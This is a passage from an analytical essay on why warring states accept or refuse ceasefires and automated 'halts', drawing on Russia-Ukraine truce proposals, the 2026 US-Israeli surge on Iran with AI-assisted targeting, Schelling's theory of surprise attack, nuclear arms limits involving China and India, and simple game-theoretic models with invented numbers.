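On 12 November 2026, three days after Nebenzya's speech, Putin proposed another limited truce to let 400 to 500 civilians leave Kostiantynivka. Russian and Ukrainian human rights commissioners would lead the evacuation, and foreign journalists would watch. Meduza found no earlier reports that hundreds of civilians were still there. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the aim was to show "who really controls Kostiantynivka". Scattered Ukrainian units remain on the northern and western outskirts, but the city would look entirely under Russian control to journalists walking through its quiet streets. Russian troops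 could also use the pause to find those units and destroy them later.

In this case, Ukraine objected to how its rival could use a pause. Dmytro Lytvyn, an adviser to Zelenskyy, warned that Russia could rotate its troops under cover of the mission. He pointed to the evacuation of Russian-held Oleshky, which Putin was using as his model. Nearly 800 people left the town during a truce from 27 October to 1 November, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua in *Путін пропонує гуманітарну місію* (2026). A Ukrainian drone filmed a team of Russian drone operators moving into the town during the evacuation. On 13 November the Kremlin said it was ready to proceed at Kostiantynivka if it received security guarantees (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Says Ready for Civilian Evacuation From Ukraine's Kostiantynivka* (2026)).

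### Is Russia the stronger side, and does it mean what it says?

Russia has the larger population, army and arms industry, and it holds about a fifth of Ukraine. But Ukraine has had success at sea and at long range. It has almost no navy, yet its missiles and sea drones drove the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. In June 2025, it used drones hidden in trucks to hit strategic bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. Trump criticized its strikes on refineries and announced a truce that would have stopped them.

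By increasing the harm the war does to Russia, these strikes should make a halt more attractive to it, as in case 5 of the model, but so far they haven't been enough. One reason may be that the people who decide don't suffer much of that harm. The French ambassador to Washington, Aurélien Lechevallier, said that Russia "needs the war in Ukraine to bolster its own leadership", and one allied intelligence service believes that Putin has to be able to declare victory to stay in power. Other services explain his refusals differently, and some European officials suspect that he is playing for time until elections in 2027 split Ukraine's supporters. If Lechevallier is right, Powell's model of a faction that benefits from war fits Russia better than a model of the state as a single decision-maker.

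Russia did accept a pause in September 2026, when Putin and Zelenskyy agreed to stop strikes on each other's capitals while American envoys held talks (CBS News' *Trump's envoys Witkoff and Kushner visit Moscow in latest push*). Comparing this agreement with the other proposals helps show which kinds of pause Russia accepts. The judgments about who stood to gain are estimates.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who stood to gain more | Russia's response |
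|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day ceasefire, March 2025 | All attacks | Ukraine, then retreating in Kursk | Agreed in principle, with conditions that blocked it |
| Pause for the capitals, September 2026 | Strikes on Moscow and Kyiv | Neither, clearly | Accepted |
| Energy truce, October 2026 | Strikes on refineries, perhaps also on power plants | Russia if refineries only, Ukraine if power plants too | Refused |
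| Election pause, October 2026 | All attacks for 60 days | Ukraine | Refused, but offered one day |
| Kostiantynivka evacuation, November 2026 | Fighting in one city | Russia | Russia's own proposal |

If rearmament were Russia's main worry, it should have objected much more strongly to the long general pauses than to the energy truce. Fighting at the front continues during an energy truce, so Ukraine could not pull whole brigades out to rest. It could repair its grid and save some air defence missiles, but that is far from the recovery Nebenzya described. The rearmament argument therefore looks like a pretext for refusing the energy truce and keeping up the pressure. It is a real reason to refuse pauses of 30 or 60 days, though probably not the decisive one, since Russia never offered a version in which both armies stopped rearming.

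The talks have not settled any of this. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, their first direct talks in nine months, and agreed only on a large prisoner exchange (NPR's *U.S. envoys meet with Putin in the Kremlin after Ukraine talks* (2026)). The American envoy Steve Witkoff then met Putin and said they had agreed on a new round that would include Europeans (Meduza's *After meeting with Putin, Witkoff says new round of peace talks agreed* (2026)). In early December Peskov said there were no firm arrangements for a round before the new year, although he would not call the process stalled. The prisoner exchange had not happened either, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В Кремле не ожидают нового раунда переговоров* (2026). Western intelligence agencies expect Putin to fight on at least until the end of winter.

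### What changes when the halt lasts minutes

The rearmament objection depends on how long the pause lasts. In thirty minutes, neither Blue nor Red would finish building a single drone, training a recruit or shipping a tank.

Reloading is still possible, and Red has the advantage because its airfields are nearby. Blue could reasonably object, but this advantage comes from geography, and a base or carrier closer to the strait would offset it. The larger worry returns if Red can keep extending the halt.

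A half-hour pause would barely reduce the pressure Russia gets from a winter of strikes on power plants. The effect on momentum, however, depends on how long the halt is compared with the battle. Thirty minutes would matter little in a war where a city takes months to fall, but if Blue's drones could destroy Red's fleet over the strait in five minutes, a halt after forty seconds would deprive Blue of most of its victory.

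That loss is greatest for the faster side. Blue's software picks targets twenty times faster than Red's, so if nothing else limited the rate of fire, Blue would fire about 48 of the 50 shots that trigger the halt. It would win the opening seconds and then have to stop. During the halt, Red's officers could read the alerts, see what Blue's drones had been doing and change tactics, which Red's software was too slow to do in the fight. A halt is meant to give people time to think, and Blue bought its software to deny Red's people that time. The war in Ukraine doesn't test this objection, because Russia's objections to a ceasefire concern territory, rearmament and pressure.

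Blue should base its decision on how much its speed would win in future fights, not on the money it has already spent, which is gone whether or not it accepts a halt. Blue keeps its faster software when the halt expires, so a single short halt only suspends its lead. A halt that Red could call repeatedly would come close to ending that lead, and automation makes such misuse easier because software can send a signal the second a battle turns.

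Blue has a reason to accept some of this loss. A fast fleet also acts on its mistakes quickly, and over the strait Blue's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile. Without a halt, Blue might win the battle in five minutes and then be in a war with Red that neither government had chosen.

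## When would the weaker side want a halt as protection?

A weaker state has the most to gain from a halt in the first hours of a war, when a sudden, massed attack could destroy its leaders, communications and missiles before anyone has ordered a reply. An attack meant to do this is called a decapitating surge. The United States and Israel opened their war on Iran with one on 28 February 2026.

### How the surge on Iran worked

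Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon briefing, held two days after the attack, at which General Dan Caine, the chairman, described the American part of it. The United States had spent a month moving fighters, tankers, munitions and two aircraft carriers into the region. Donald Trump's final order, which ended with "No aborts. Good luck," came on the afternoon of 27 February.

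Cyber and space units first disrupted Iran's sensors and communications, so its forces couldn't see what was coming or talk to each other. More than 100 aircraft then launched in a single wave, while ships and ground units fired missiles. The first targets included command centres, military communications, air defences, missile sites and the navy, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and Israel struck hundreds more.

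The attack began at 9:45 in the morning in Tehran. Caine said an Israeli "trigger event" had set the timing, which fits how Iran's leaders were killed. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that a strike on a meeting of senior officials killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in the first hour. The first day's strikes also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the chief of the armed forces, the defence minister and the head of Khamenei's military office, who coordinated the branches of the security forces. The dead therefore included the people who would have ordered Iran's retaliation and the official who would have relayed the order.

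### What automated targeting adds

Before a strike, someone has to find a target, confirm what it is, choose a weapon and approve the attack. The defender can use that time to move missile launchers, send leaders to separate shelters and repair broken links. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, so that his officers could decide "faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans always make the final decision to shoot.

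The main tool was the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes it as central to the campaign's targeting.

It is less clear how much of the opening surge depended on Maven. Caine spoke of months and in some cases years of planning, and planners don't need software to find a headquarters already on their list. The published counts also suggest that planners prepared the first day's strikes by hand and that fast targeting mattered more afterwards, when the targets included launchers that could move. American forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day but had reached only about 1,250 after two, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*.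 The total passed 2,000 by 5 March and 5,500 by 11 March, an average of nearly 600 a day between those dates. These counts are rounded minimums, so they are weak evidence.

Speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

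### Did it work?

The two sides' supporters disagree about what the surge did to Iran's command. On 4 March US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that so many leaders had died that Iran's military could not communicate effectively, let alone mount a sustained offensive. Olay's *Four Days In, Hegseth, Caine Say U.S. Making Decisive Progress in Iran* also reports Caine's figure that Iranian ballistic missile launches had fallen by 86 percent since the first day. Launches could have fallen because commanders had lost contact with their units, but they could equally have fallen because Iran had lost its launchers or was saving its missiles.

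By Cooper's own count, Iran had by then fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones, which suggests that its military could still respond. Iran quickly replaced its dead commanders, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. The Revolutionary Guards had reorganised into provincial commands in 2008, partly to keep fighting if Tehran was cut off, which may have helped.

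Cooper later told the Senate that his forces had achieved their objectives in less than 40 days (War Department, *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*). But the strategist John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that AI-aided air power failed against Iran. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Cooper and Arquilla may both be right, since Cooper is describing the damage to Iran's forces and Arquilla the result of the war. A weaker state planning for such an attack can expect to suffer terrible losses and still have weapons left to hit back with, which a halt would also stop.

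### The fear of being second

Fear of a surge can cause a war before any surge begins. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could turn a small chance of attack into a large one, even between two rational players.

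Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose neither Red, the weaker side, nor Blue wants a war. Red would lose 100 if Blue struck first, 40 if Red struck first, and nothing if neither attacked, so it should strike if it thinks the chance of a Blue attack is above 40 percent. It puts the chance at 30 percent, so it holds back but readies its missiles as a precaution. Blue sees this and moves its bombers forward. Red now puts the chance at 45 percent and attacks.

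Schelling and Morton Halperin proposed a remedy in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Cameron describes in *Negotiating Primacy*. They argued that nuclear missiles gave such an advantage to whoever fired first that both superpowers kept their forces ready to strike first or be "a close second". Arms control should therefore reduce what a state gains by acting quickly and what it loses by responding slowly. The superpowers could limit weapons accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles, or ban defences that could stop a retaliation already weakened by a first strike. They could also favour forces that can survive an attack, because a state that can still retaliate after being hit doesn't have to fire first. In the example, a measure that halved Red's loss from being struck first would raise its threshold for attacking from 40 to 80 percent.

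Fewer weapons do not always make a surprise attack less tempting. Schelling notes in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise can reverse the usual preference for lower missile limits. If a first strike destroyed four-fifths of the victim's missiles whatever their number, a limit of 100 would leave the victim 20 to retaliate with, while a limit of 1,000 would leave 200.

A mutual halt fits Schelling and Halperin's aim of reducing the advantage of striking first, since an attacker gains little if its weapons stop after the first minute. But they also wanted the victim to keep its ability to retaliate, which a halt suspends.

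### How much obedience is enough?

Whether Red should want a halt depends on whether Blue's weapons would obey it. The test below is an original illustration with invented numbers.

Blue attacks, and a halt signal goes out. Blue's forces obey with chance h, which has nothing to do with the share H in the earlier model. Red's forces always obey. If Blue's obey too, the halt saves Red a loss of L. If they don't, Red's weapons have stopped while Blue's continue, and Red loses a reply worth R to it. The halt helps Red if

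hL > (1 − h)R, which means h > R/(L + R).

Suppose L is 100 and R is 60. Red would lose 160 in an attack it couldn't answer, but a reply would reduce its net loss to 100. The break-even chance that Blue's forces will obey the halt is 60/160, or 0.375, and Red should want the halt if it believes the chance is higher than that.

The chance of an attack doesn't appear in the formula. A halt matters only if an attack comes, so a likelier attack scales up the gain and the loss together:

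| Chance that Blue obeys | Red's expected gain if an attack is 10% likely | Red's expected gain if an attack is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 42 |

Fear of attack raises the stakes of the decision, but it is no reason to accept a halt that the attacker would probably ignore. A frightened government might still accept any protection it is offered.

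The threshold rises with the value of the reply Red would give up by stopping. If that reply would be worth only 10, a 9 percent chance of obedience is enough. A state with a strong reply needs a much higher chance. Delay also raises the threshold. If the halt comes after most of the damage, so that obedience would save only 20, the break-even chance for a reply worth 60 rises to 75 percent.

In the war model of Leventoğlu and Slantchev, a side that holds back while its rival fights bears the whole risk of collapse. A side that obeys a halt while its rival doesn't is in that position.

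Red also has to estimate h for the situation it wants protection from. Blue's drones might obey 95 percent of halts in exercises and accidental clashes but almost none in a planned surge, because a government that intended to surprise Red would disable the halt first. A halt therefore protects Red much better against a flash war that neither side ordered than against a decapitating surge.

### What Washington and Tehran said about stopping

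The surge on Iran was planned, and forces under a "No aborts" order are unlikely to have obeyed a signal from Tehran. The two governments had been negotiating in the weeks before, and each says the other used the talks as cover. Hegseth said Iran was stalling to rebuild its missile stocks. Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 6 December that "it was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table".

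Neither side wanted to stop at first. Hegseth said on 4 March that American and Israeli aircraft would fly over Tehran "until we decide it's over", and two days later Trump ruled out any deal except unconditional surrender. In late March an Iranian official said Iran would end the war when it chose and on its own conditions. In early April Iran rejected a draft 45-day ceasefire and asked instead for a permanent end to the war, reparations and the lifting of sanctions. One prominent Iranian hardliner argued that the United States would use any ceasefire to prepare its next attack.

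Iran accepted a two-week, Pakistan-mediated ceasefire on 8 April. Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges and set a deadline for that night. The Financial Times reported that Washington had pressed Pakistan to arrange the pause. On 21 April, Trump extended the ceasefire without an end date but kept up a naval blockade of Iran.

In June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal. It broke down on 8 July with an exchange of fire (Scripps News, *Iran launches missiles at Gulf states after new US strikes*, 2026). In August a senior Iranian official said the two sides were not discussing an extension (The Jerusalem Post, *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*). By November the US vice president was seeking another ceasefire (Open Magazine, *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New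 Ceasefire*, 2026). Araghchi says "there is no trust" but that diplomacy remains possible (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). The two sides are still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March.

The stronger side has often been the one asking for a pause, which looks odd if halts protect the weaker side. The break-even test offers a possible explanation. By April, Iran had suffered the losses that a halt in February might have prevented. It had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, and the ceasefire terms required it to reopen the strait. A halt would therefore protect less than it would have in February and require Iran to give up more. Trump's threat to Iran's power plants raised what it could still lose, and within hours Iran agreed to stop. This is only one reading of the timing, since Iran also presented the ceasefire as an American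 surrender to its terms.

### Who calls the halt when the leaders are gone?

A surge starts by cutting the links a government would use to call a halt. By the time Iran's interim leadership council took over on 1 March, American forces had hit more than 1,000 targets. A person or system outside the capital would therefore need the authority to send the signal.

Red could let field commanders trigger the halt. They are harder to kill all at once, but a commander sees only one part of the front and might stop the whole fleet because of a local defeat. A neutral country could instead watch both sides by satellite and send both the signal to halt. It would survive the attack, but it would have to work out what was happening within minutes, and Pakistan's mediation in the spring took weeks.

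Software could call a halt fast enough, either when it detects explosions at several command posts or when a routine message from the capital fails to arrive. Such a trigger is a warning system, and Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* that warning systems can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

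Suppose the trigger raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days and a real surge comes once in 50 years. Red would see about 18 false halts for every real one. Demanding more evidence would reduce the false halts but delay the real one, leaving less to save. Busy airspace makes the problem worse. On 4 December, after Iranian drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the area. The US military preliminarily attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting".

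A false halt is much less dangerous than a false order to retaliate, as long as both fleets stop. The worse risk is that Blue could trigger a halt on purpose, then attack with weapons set to ignore it. If Red's drones over the strait had to stop whenever they lost contact, Blue could do this by jamming them.

### Why the stronger side might want its rival to feel safe

Blue also benefits if Red trusts the halt, because Red is then less likely to strike first. In the earlier example, Red would strike first if it put the chance of a Blue attack above 40 percent. If Red expects Blue to obey a halt half the time, its expected loss from being attacked falls from 100 to 80. Red would then strike first only if it put the chance of an attack above 50 percent, assuming it would still lose 40 by doing so. If Red believed Blue was more than 75 percent likely to obey, it would do better to wait even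 if it was certain of an attack.

A halt that Red distrusts has the opposite effect. If Red sees only a 20 percent chance that Blue will obey, the expected loss rises to 128 and Red's threshold drops to 31 percent, so Blue's offer makes Red quicker to shoot.

Besides striking early, Red could respond to its fear by letting local commanders fire without orders, or by having software launch when the capital goes silent. Either would make a surge less attractive to Blue but could also start a war over a broken cable. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called for American nuclear forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Blue has reason to want the same of Red's forces, because Blue would be their target. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, also from 1960, argues that a state can improve its military position by cooperating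 with an enemy against surprise attack.

A stronger state may still prefer an insecure rival. Hegseth complained that Iran's missiles and drones formed "a conventional shield" behind which it could build a nuclear bomb. On that view, a rival that feels safe from attack becomes harder to coerce and more willing to take risks. If Blue wants to keep the option of a surge, it will not want a halt that works. Otherwise, it gives up little by making the halt reliable, but it will have difficulty convincing Red, which has just watched what happened to Iran during negotiations.

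## When would the weaker side refuse a halt?

Even a halt Blue would obey could be a bad deal for Red. It might make Red's past losses permanent. If it limits weapons, it might keep Red weaker just as Red was catching up. Standing down could also deprive Red of the quick response it relies on to deter an attack. And Red may gain by fighting on, even in a war it will probably lose.

### Losses that become permanent

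Turkey landed troops in Cyprus on 20 July 1974 and held only a foothold in the north when a ceasefire began two days later. Turkey, the stronger side, used the ceasefire to bring in more troops and tanks, then attacked again on 14 August. When a second ceasefire stopped the fighting two days later, it held more than a third of the island. The second ceasefire has preserved those gains, and its line still divides Cyprus more than 50 years later.

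In the earlier model, B refuses a freeze when A already holds much more than A could expect to win by fighting on. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning the prize but has seized 85 percent of it in a surprise attack. If fighting on would do B damage worth 0.2 of the prize, B can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from continuing the war. Under a freeze that was certain to hold, B would keep only 0.15, so it should refuse. Surprise attacks can easily create such a gap, because the attacker takes ground it could not have taken from a prepared enemy.

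A frozen line is not always permanent. In May 1994 Azerbaijan accepted a ceasefire that left Armenian forces holding Nagorno-Karabakh and much of the land around it. Azerbaijan then used its oil income to build a far stronger army equipped with Turkish and Israeli drones. It recovered most of the lost land in 2020 and the rest in 2023. Ukraine was also willing to accept a freeze in October 2026. It may expect to lose more by fighting on than by accepting the line, or it may not regard the line as final.

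### China and three-way limits

Freezing weapons at current numbers hurts a state most when it is catching up. China is the clearest current case. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's total at about 600, with more in production. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

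New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for a year, but a US official said Trump wanted "a better agreement" (Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump hoped a new agreement would include China.

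China's ambassador Shen Jian said that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces were "not on the same scale" as those of the United States and Russia. Fortune (2026) also reports that he accused Washington of exaggerating China's buildup to excuse its own "nuclear hegemony". He urged the United States to accept Putin's offer, so China did want limits on the two larger arsenals.

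On 16 October Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join denuclearization talks with the United States and Russia at this stage (ifeng's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026)). The same day China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions" (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)).

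Xi, Putin and Trump then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but no arms limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. That omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Mao and Li had restated the old one a month earlier.

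Trump said that morning that China's condition for stopping its buildup was that the United States give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. A freeze at January's numbers would leave the United States with about eight warheads for each Chinese one. After a cut of 2,000, it would still have about five for each.

The fear of permanent inferiority explains why China would reject a freeze at current numbers, but not why it would reject an equal ceiling. If the United States, Russia and China could each deploy 1,550 warheads, China could more than double its arsenal. But Washington is unlikely to offer that. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution argue that the United States cannot let Russia and China each match it. Russia and China won't accept limits that leave their combined forces smaller than America's.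 Any treaty would also need inspections, which could reveal where China's forces are, and a small force is safer when the enemy doesn't know its location.

Politics may matter as much as the number of weapons. Tong Zhao studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) describes a growing insistence among Chinese officials that China and the United States repair their political relationship before dealing with nuclear weapons. In a later essay, which Semafor summarised in May 2026, he argued that China's buildup came largely from a belief that apparent weakness invited American assertiveness. On this account, a limit that left China looking weak would defeat the purpose of the buildup, even if China had enough warheads to retaliate. Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) attributes the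 state of the nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy.

Feng (2026) writes in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Chinese leaders see American calls for arms control as an attempt to constrain them, but also use their willingness to talk as a bargaining chip. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 after the United States sold more weapons to Taiwan. A state that wanted only to protect its retaliatory force would have less reason to link nuclear talks to those sales.

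It is unclear how long China will keep refusing. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the country's leaders have always sized the force against whichever state they considered the main adversary, whereas many in Washington see a sprint toward parity. If he is right, China's leaders might accept a limit once they judge the force sufficient against the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* describes one scholar's similar argument that a larger arsenal will push China towards arms control. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, already saw pressure on China to take part. Both Shen and Mao limited their refusals to "this stage", so the position could change later.

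### India and the test ban

India has long objected to rules that preserve other states' advantage. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, but India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In return it would get a promise from the recognised powers to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. India has never signed. Jaswant Singh, who became its foreign minister in 1998, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

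India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, although it had campaigned for a test ban since Jawaharlal Nehru proposed one in 1954. Its negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, said it would not sign, "not now, nor later". By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, China 45 and India one. The treaty banned nuclear explosions but allowed computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which are most useful to a state with data from many past explosions. India also wanted the ban tied to a timetable for disarmament and didn't get one. The treaty could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, and India resented the pressure.

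China joined the test ban only after it had finished its own tests. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026* (2026) dates China's testing moratorium to 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. Li now says that no one may challenge the consensus against testing. The United States accuses China of secretly testing again, which China denies. China therefore defends a rule that helps it stay ahead of India, but rejects limits that would keep it behind the United States.

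India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, gained what the test ban would have denied it, and then declared its own moratorium. But Pakistan, its weaker rival, tested within weeks and acquired an open nuclear deterrent against India's larger army.

### Could a race leave the weaker side further behind?

A state that rejects a limit also leaves its rival free to build. After six months without a limit, Blue's 3,000 drones would have become 5,400 and Red's 1,000 only 1,300, increasing Blue's lead from 3:1 to more than 4:1. Red would have been better off with a cap at the start, even one that kept it behind Blue. Japan reasoned similarly in 1922 when it accepted a lower naval limit than the United States.

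China is currently catching up, because it is adding warheads while the American total stays roughly level. That could change now that New START is gone. The United States keeps nearly 2,000 warheads in storage, about three times China's whole arsenal, and could load some of them onto missiles it already has.

The Soviet Union took this risk and caught up. In 1964, when it was far behind, it rejected an American proposal to freeze both sides' long-range nuclear forces. By 1972 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, but military spending was a heavy burden on its smaller economy.

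A nuclear power can also become safer even as it falls further behind. As in Schelling's example of missile limits, a larger Chinese arsenal would leave more warheads to retaliate with after a first strike. Extra American warheads would matter only if they reduced the share of Chinese warheads that survived. The warning about losing a race is therefore more persuasive for drones, which have to fight the other side's drones, than for nuclear missiles, which only need to get through in large enough numbers.

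### Missiles off alert

The United States and Russia each keep hundreds of nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes. A state takes a missile off alert by making a change that takes hours or days to reverse, such as removing the warhead. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 missiles off alert, and about a week later Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking some 500 Soviet missiles off alert. Many of these weapons were already due for retirement.

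Advocates of standing down missiles wanted to go much further. Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel made the case in *Scientific American* in 1997. In January 1995, Russian radar operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. If Russia's missiles had needed a day to prepare, officials would have found the mistake before a launch was possible.

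The main objection is that a crisis could start a race to restore missiles, leaving the slower side open to attack. Suppose Red has 100 missiles at bases that Blue can locate and needs 24 hours to make them ready, while Blue needs six. If both start together, Blue has 18 hours in which it could destroy Red's missiles before they could be fired. Red would therefore want to start at the first hint of trouble, and Blue would see the crews at work and start as well, creating the spiral of mutual fear that Schelling described.

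Russia was close to this position in the 1990s. Most of its missile submarines were in port and most of its mobile launchers were in garages, where relatively few warheads could destroy them. Russia could still launch its missiles before American warheads arrived, but standing down would have removed that option. Stronger states raise the objection too. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that reducing alert levels could give an adversary a reason to attack before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert.

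Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted the United States to move first, partly by standing down the accurate warheads that most threatened Russian silos. Advocates also argue that a state can protect itself by hiding some of its missiles. If Red had 20 missiles on submarines that Blue couldn't find, Blue's 18-hour lead would matter much less. The submarines wouldn't have to be ready to fire immediately, because Blue couldn't destroy them while they prepared.

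Inspectors could warn each side if the other began restoring its missiles, but those warnings might also start a race to restore them. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued for taking missiles out of action without inspections, so that an enemy never knows which ones are disabled and can't time an attack.

China's experience partly supports the advocates. For decades, by most outside accounts, it stored its warheads apart from its missiles and relied on tunnels and secrecy to keep enough of them safe. This suggests a weaker side can do without a quick response if its forces are hard to find. But the US Defense Department says China is now preparing to launch some missiles on warning of an attack, so its leaders may no longer trust concealment alone.

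Few of these answers would help Red over the strait. Its drones are in plain view during a halt, and Blue has to be able to see that they have stopped. Red could keep other weapons hidden elsewhere, but only if the halt did not require it to reveal them.

### Fighting to hold on

A side that expects to lose a war may still prefer to fight it slowly. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) opens with the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka from 1983. The government eventually destroyed them, but for more than two decades they ruled their own territory, with a capital, courts and a bank.

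In most models of war, the fighting ends at once. Here it lasts for T years, at a yearly cost of cA to A and cB to B. As in the earlier model, p is A's chance of winning the whole prize, but q is now the share that A holds while the fighting lasts. The sides may also differ in patience. A values a benefit next year at δA times the same benefit today, and B at δB times. No settlement satisfies both if

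(δAᵀ − δBᵀ)(p − q) > (1 − δAᵀ)cA + (1 − δBᵀ)cB.

The left side is large when A is much more patient than B and likely to win much more than it holds during the war. The paper calls the second gap, p − q, A's "unrealized potential". The right side is the cost of the war.

In the invented example below, A has a 90 percent chance of winning but holds 20 percent of the prize while the war lasts. Each side bears a loss of 0.05 a year, and A values a gain next year at 0.95 of the same gain this year.

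| Length of war | B's value of next year | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over at once | 0.70 | 90% | 10% | Yes, just |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 73% | 64% | No |
| 5 years | 0.95 | 73% | 25% | Yes |
| 60 years | 0.70 | 18% | 75% | Yes |

In the five-year war, an impatient B wants nearly two-thirds of the prize because it can enjoy four-fifths of the prize until it loses. A wants nearly three-quarters because it cares about the decades after its probable victory. If B were as patient as A, it would care more about its coming defeat, and the two could settle. They could also settle if the war lasted 60 years, because even a patient A would put little value on a victory so far away.

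Both would gain if B kept its share for five years without fighting and then handed it over. But when the five years ended, B would do better to fight and keep its share longer. A expects this and refuses the deal, which makes stalling another commitment problem.

The paper's other main cases are Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was the side trying to gain time. It had far more military power than its enemies but could not win outright, and its leaders were less patient. These cases illustrate the model but don't really test it, because nobody can measure a government's patience separately from its decision to fight.

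A halt that froze the front line would suit a stalling side. B would keep its four-fifths without further losses from fighting, and A would refuse. *Stall Wars* therefore explains a narrower case, in which the weaker side refuses because the halt would make it give up something it can keep only by fighting. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which the April ceasefire terms required it to end, may have been one example. Similarly, Red might welcome a halt that left it on the two islets it had seized but reject one that sent both fleets back to their old patrol lines.

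### Telling protection from a trap

Whether a rising state should accept a halt depends on what the halt freezes. Azerbaijan could grow stronger behind a frozen front line because the 1994 ceasefire did not limit its army. If the ceasefire had also frozen both sides' forces, Azerbaijan would probably have remained too weak to recover the land it had lost. By contrast, a limit on warheads would stop the growth in China's arsenal that is improving its position.

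A weaker side that is falling behind should want a halt that limits weapons as well as attacks. If a six-month halt stopped only attacks, Red, the weaker side, would probably lose ground because Blue has larger factories. A cap on drones during the halt would remove most of that danger. Red should also check that the terms bind both sides, unlike those that Russia offered Ukraine at Istanbul.

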